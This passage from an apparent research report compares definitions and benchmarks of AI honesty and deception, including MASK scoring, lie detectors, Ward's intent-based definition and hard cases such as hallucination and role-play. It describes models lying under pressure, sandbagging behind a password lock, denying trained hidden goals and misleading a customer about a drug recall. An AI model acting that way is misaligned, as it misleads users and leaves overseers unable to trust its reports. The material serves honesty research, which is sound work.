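| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
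| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 35.8% | 23.0% |

The MASK benchmark's honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored highest with 87%, although it rarely gave an honest answer. It usually had no consistent belief to contradict. A reader's comment on *The MASK Benchmark* proposes dividing honest answers by honest answers plus lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then lead with 63%, and Llama 3.2 1B would get 51%.

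The scoring also affects the paper's main finding. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. The negative correlation weakened when the researchers left out examples where a model had no belief, and disappeared when they also required a model to avoid lying in all ten tries. The evidence that larger models are less honest is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are no more honest.

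Newer models have done much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the highest honesty score in October 2026 was 96.3%, compared with 72.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scale AI's *MASK* page already showed a top score of 96.1% in September 2025. About 25–35% of responses are evasive or come from models without a clear belief, so a model that scores 96% probably gives an explicitly honest answer in no more than about 70% of cases. Progress has been uneven. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent study, reports on seven newer models without naming them. Two were much more honest than the original trend predicts, but several others were on or below the trend line.

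### When a contradiction may not be a lie

The MASK researchers checked 150 examples by hand, and their judgments agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they also asked it whether its answer had been honest, and its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had more trouble with their labels in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a later study of about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, some of them from MASK. They first labelled an answer a lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answer or changed in a suspicious way. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels with full information about each case and changed about a quarter of them. Many of the doubtful cases involved *sycophancy*, where a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. Adding a user's opinion to a question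 sometimes changed the model's answer at random, towards the opinion or away from it, and the original labels had counted every change towards it as a lie.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest three reasons why an apparent lie might not be one:

- The model may not know why it answered as it did. In one setting, examples in the prompt taught it that a star marks the right answer. It then chose a starred wrong answer and justified it from the subject matter, perhaps because whatever produced the explanation had no access to the influence of the star.
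- The answer may be a reflex, like the camouflage of a stick insect, which misleads birds without any plan.
- Playing a role may change what the model believes for as long as it plays it.

The first and third possibilities are problems for any definition based on belief. The second is a problem only if a lie requires intent, because a model that recognises an answer as false and gives it by reflex has still said something that conflicts with its knowledge state.

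The researchers also trained models to detect lies. Given a random lie and a random truthful answer, a detector rated the lie as more suspicious 95% of the time if it had trained on that type of lie, but only 70–75% of the time for other types. The detectors may have learned to recognize each setting rather than anything lies have in common. Or sycophancy, denials of ability and false press statements may have little in common inside a model, in which case "lie" may be too broad a category for building detectors.

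### Anthropic's definition of a lie

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, who count any statement that a model believes to be false as a lie, left intent out of the definition as well as the test. An appendix to their 2025 study lists three things that a lie does not require:

- *Deceptive intent.* If a user writes "Respond incorrectly: what is the capital of France?" and the model answers "Toronto", it has lied, although it probably doesn't expect the user to believe it.
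- *Awareness at the time.* A model that generally knows the capital of France but names another city in a moment of confusion has also lied.
- *Bad behaviour.* A lie may be exactly what the user asked for.

A model that really believed Toronto was the capital, and said so consistently in many contexts, would not be lying.

They chose this definition because it picks out exactly those false statements that someone could in principle detect using only the model that made them. If models come to know more than their overseers, nobody will be able to check the models' answers against outside knowledge, but people might still be able to check them against what the models believe. Developers who expect false statements in some context, such as a game, can ignore warnings about them there.

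That is a good argument for building such a detector, but it justifies the second item on the list only as a way of finding errors. A momentarily confused model is more like the person with a name on the tip of her tongue, and calling it a liar would confuse a failure of recall with dishonesty. Wang and colleagues say that detecting such a lie may require getting the model to consider whether the statement is true, which it wasn't doing when it made the statement.

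The study used five settings:

| Setting | What the model says | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Pressure | Wrong multiple-choice answers when the user hints at misuse | It answers correctly when asked neutrally |
| Password Lock | Wrong answers to maths problems unless the prompt contains a password | It is right at least 75% of the time with the password |
| Secret Side Constraint | That it knows of no secret instruction | It obeys the instruction, which is in code |
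| Auditing | That it has no hidden goal | Other ways of prompting it produce hints of the goal |
| MASK | False statements under pressure | It answers truthfully without the pressure |

Harm Pressure and MASK used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as released. For the other settings, researchers had trained a model to give the false answers.

The evidence of belief is weakest for Password Lock, because this model normally gets the problems wrong. Wang and colleagues showed the model its own solutions, still without the password, and asked whether they contained errors. It gave flawed solutions a higher error score than correct ones in 87% of pairs. When they had the model write the user's next message, the imagined user pointed out an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones. The model seems to recognise many of its errors when asked, but it is less clear whether it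 recognises them while writing.

Across the five settings, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. The most effective training used examples from outside those settings in which a prompt encourages dishonesty and the model answers honestly anyway. This training raised the average to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. The models improved least on hidden goals, where honesty reached 36% with this kind of training and 10% with prompting alone.

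Detecting lies was harder to improve. Models asked whether a transcript contained false statements ranked lies above truthful answers in 82% of pairs, and models with honesty training did so in 88%. Probes of the models' activations did worse. The direct question worked well, which suggests that models trained to lie about one thing don't automatically learn to defend the lie elsewhere. But Wang and colleagues made little effort to create models that would defend their lies, so the result may not hold for a model that has learned to keep its lies consistent.

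### Hedges that match a model's own uncertainty

MASK and Anthropic's study deal with plain answers that are either believed or not. A related line of work asks whether phrases such as "I think" and "I'm not sure" match how uncertain a model is. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compare two quantities. *Decisiveness* is how likely the statement sounds from its wording alone. *Intrinsic confidence* in an answer A is how rarely the model contradicts it when asked again:

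$$\text{conf}(A)=1-\frac{\text{number of sampled answers that contradict } A}{\text{number of sampled answers}}.$$

Suppose a model is asked ten times when an actor was born, and it says 1961 six times and 1962 four times. Its intrinsic confidence in 1961 is 0.6. The sentence "She was born in 1961" has a decisiveness of about 1, so the gap between decisiveness and confidence is about 0.4. "I think it was 1961, but I'm not certain" might have a decisiveness of 0.6, which would leave no gap. In this report's terms, decisiveness is r and intrinsic confidence is a measure of c.

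Yona and colleagues found that models were poor at this. *MetaFaith* (2025) found the same for a wider range of models, although better prompting improved their scores by up to 61%. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the best models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. A model that never hedges would score about 0.5 if the score is 1 minus the average gap and every level of confidence has equal weight. If so, hedges still convey little about how consistently a model would repeat its answer.

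Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, added hedges to a model's answers according to how much those answers varied, then trained the model on the result. Its wording reflected its uncertainty more faithfully, and the distribution of its answers stayed the same. This method trains the wording to match the variation in the model's answers, whereas Damani and colleagues' Brier reward trains a model's reported confidence to match how often its answers are right.

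But like any count of repeated answers, it makes a lie told every time look perfectly faithful. Researchers could catch the lies told to Alice with a test like MASK, by asking the same question under another name.

### Deception as an intended effect

The main rival definition treats deception as something an agent does to another agent for a reason. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed it in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), using *structural causal games*, which are causal diagrams like Friedl and colleagues' but with more than one agent. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state its three conditions. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if

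1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention both depend on how an agent would behave. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues build their definition of intention in three steps. In the first, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, were it also guaranteed to cause that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he foresees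 that he will.

The second step allows an agent to have several reasons for an action. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and none of these benefits would be enough on its own. She intends all three, because if they were all guaranteed anyway, she would have no reason to give. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but she does not intend this, because it is not part of her reason to give. The third step excludes results that happen by luck. A spy signals submarines to head towards a minefield, but sometimes the signal fails and a submarine heads there by chance. The spy intends the result only when his signal causes it.

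Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition of deception to a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice and then decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak).

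In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending and would get only 1 by retreating. Defending every time is worth

$$0.9\times3+0.1\times2=2.9$$

points on average, while the honest policy of retreating when weak is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the opponent were guaranteed not to attack, the honest policy would be worth 3. The signaller would then have no reason to defend when weak, so it defends in order to prevent an attack, which meets the first condition.

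The opponent acts as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. So when the signaller is weak, the opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller doesn't believe this, so all three conditions hold.

Nobody in the game says anything, so a definition based on reports would have nothing to compare with a credence unless we counted defending as a report. The third condition requires only that the signaller not believe φ, so a signaller with no view on φ can deceive too. The weak signaller defends whatever its type, so on the behavioural test it has no belief about its type, even though it has just observed its type. An agent's "beliefs" in this sense can leave out a lot of what it knows.

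The first condition also concerns the target's decision rather than its belief. The dog in Smith and colleagues' example meets the condition if it would stop whining once the door was sure to open, even if it has no idea what its owner thinks. Intention in this sense is much easier to attribute to machines than intention in the ordinary sense, but some would say that it is no longer an intention to *deceive*.

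Ward and colleagues define intention partly in reply to researchers who left intent out of their definition of lying because it is "not clearly defined" for language models. They argue that intention is now clear enough to test by changing an agent's situation and observing what it does. They have shown that intention can be defined without circularity, but testing for it is harder. Their behavioural version is equivalent to intention in the agent's own model of the world only if the agent adapts optimally to a wide range of changes. Language models often don't, and changing the prompt can also change what they believe.

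A formal definition can also guide training. Sahbane and colleagues removed the signaller's influence on the opponent during training, and the signaller learned to retreat when weak. In a second game, an agent could earn points only by informing another agent, so this method left it with nothing to learn. A *shield* that used the three conditions to reject deceptive policies found the best honest policy in both games, but it had to check every possible situation, which is feasible only in tiny games.

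### Effects without intentions

Some researchers define deception by its effects. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a system as deceptive if its signals systematically produce beliefs that differ from the system's own and lead people to act in its favour. This definition avoids attributing intention, but the paper describes intention-based analysis as essential when a system has an explicit hostile goal or its written reasoning suggests manipulation.

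*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues for keeping the distinction between intended and unintended falsehoods. A language model might repeat a popular misconception because its training made those words likely, or it might choose a false statement because the statement will mislead. Either way, the listener ends up with the same false belief. The paper accepts broad definitions for classifying risks but argues that they are too coarse to explain why a model did something. Developers need that explanation to choose a remedy. Better data may correct a misconception, but a model that chooses statements because they mislead would still have a reason to mislead after its facts improved.

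### Six hard cases

The definitions can be compared on the same cases. In the first two, a user is planning a Saturday picnic, and the assistant's credence in rain that day is 0.9.

| Case | Contradicts the model's own neutral answer? | Report conflicts with its knowledge state? | Deception on Ward's three conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Misleading truth*: it says only that the last three Saturdays were dry | no | no | yes, if it says so to keep the picnic going |
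| *Withheld knowledge*: it recommends a site and doesn't mention a flood warning | no | no | yes, if it is silent for that reason |
| *Role-play*: asked to play a medieval astronomer, it says the Sun goes round the Earth | yes | only if we take the line as its own report | no, because nobody is misled |
| *Kept ignorant*: its developer removed all accident reports from its data, and it calls a product safe | no | no | no |
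| *Trained into a false belief*: its developer trained it to believe the product is safe | no | no | no |
| *Hallucination*: it invents a stranger's birthday and states it flatly | no, if its answers vary | yes | no, unless it wants to influence the user |

**True statements and silence.** Only the definition with intent counts the first two cases as dishonest, as most people would. But under that definition, if Saturday turns out dry, the user's belief was true and nobody has deceived her, even though the assistant behaved no better. That fits the word "deceive", which implies success, but a rule for assistants should also cover attempts.

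Someone who prefers to define honesty without intent can treat it as only one requirement and add a duty to volunteer important information. MASK takes this narrower view of honesty by excluding omissions, and Hopkins and colleagues warn that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. One could also widen what counts as the report. An evaluator could estimate what an ordinary listener would conclude from the whole answer and compare that with the assistant's credence. If such a listener would give rain a 30% chance after hearing about the dry Saturdays, the answer is 0.6 away from the assistant's credence of 0.9. This requires a model of listeners, as Krauss's condition does, but the evaluator can supply it. But the assistant would get the blame for misunderstandings it couldn't have foreseen, which an intent condition prevents.

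None of the three tests classifies a system as dishonest if its developer has kept it ignorant or trained it into a convenient false belief. The intent theorist can say that the developer is the deceiver and the system is the instrument. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) assesses intent at the level of design, and treats an outcome as intentional if producing it is the reason the system is structured as it is. Someone removed the accident reports, perhaps to sell more of the product, and an investigator can look for evidence of that motive in the company's records.

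A definition based on knowledge states is also insufficient on its own. Exposing strategic delusion requires comparing the system's credences with frequencies or between roles, and a posterior based on the censored data would also be biased. Proponents of either definition therefore have to examine how the system formed its beliefs, and for that purpose the developer's intentions are much easier to investigate than the model's.

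The definition with intent is more lenient on hallucinations. If a model has a credence of 1 in 365 in a date and states it flatly, it sounds far surer than it is, whether or not it has any goal regarding the user. MASK doesn't detect this mismatch, because a model that gives a different date each time has no belief to contradict. Friedl and colleagues' definition permits the answer if the date is the model's best guess. Comparing the confidence the model expresses, r, with its credence, c, reveals the mismatch.

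Those who define deception by intent argue that a hallucination is a different kind of fault and shouldn't be called deception. This is a fair point about terminology, and *AI Deception* makes the same distinction even though its definition of deception doesn't require intention. But the user needs protection from an unfounded date whatever we call it, and she can't see why the model produced it. A standard that covered only intended deception would leave out hallucination, which is probably much more common.

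The astronomer role-play is an easy case for the intent theorist, since the user asked for a performance and knows it is one. Wang and colleagues admit that their definition is ambiguous here. "Harry Potter is a teenage wizard" is false of the real world but true of the books, so a tester first has to decide which statement the model made. They also answer that developers can ignore warnings about fiction, but that works only if somebody can tell when a listener also takes it as fiction.

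Commercial roles are harder to judge. In a MASK scenario that Hopkins and colleagues describe, the model speaks for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination. It has instructions to emphasise a packaging defect, and it tells a customer that the defect caused the recall. She has no reason to think it is playing a role. A test without intent would count the statement as a lie because it contradicts the information in the model's instructions. Under Ward's definition, the answer depends on whether the model would still have said it if the customer were certain to stay calm and keep buying anyway. If it would, it was probably just following its instructions, and the intention to deceive belonged to whoever wrote them.
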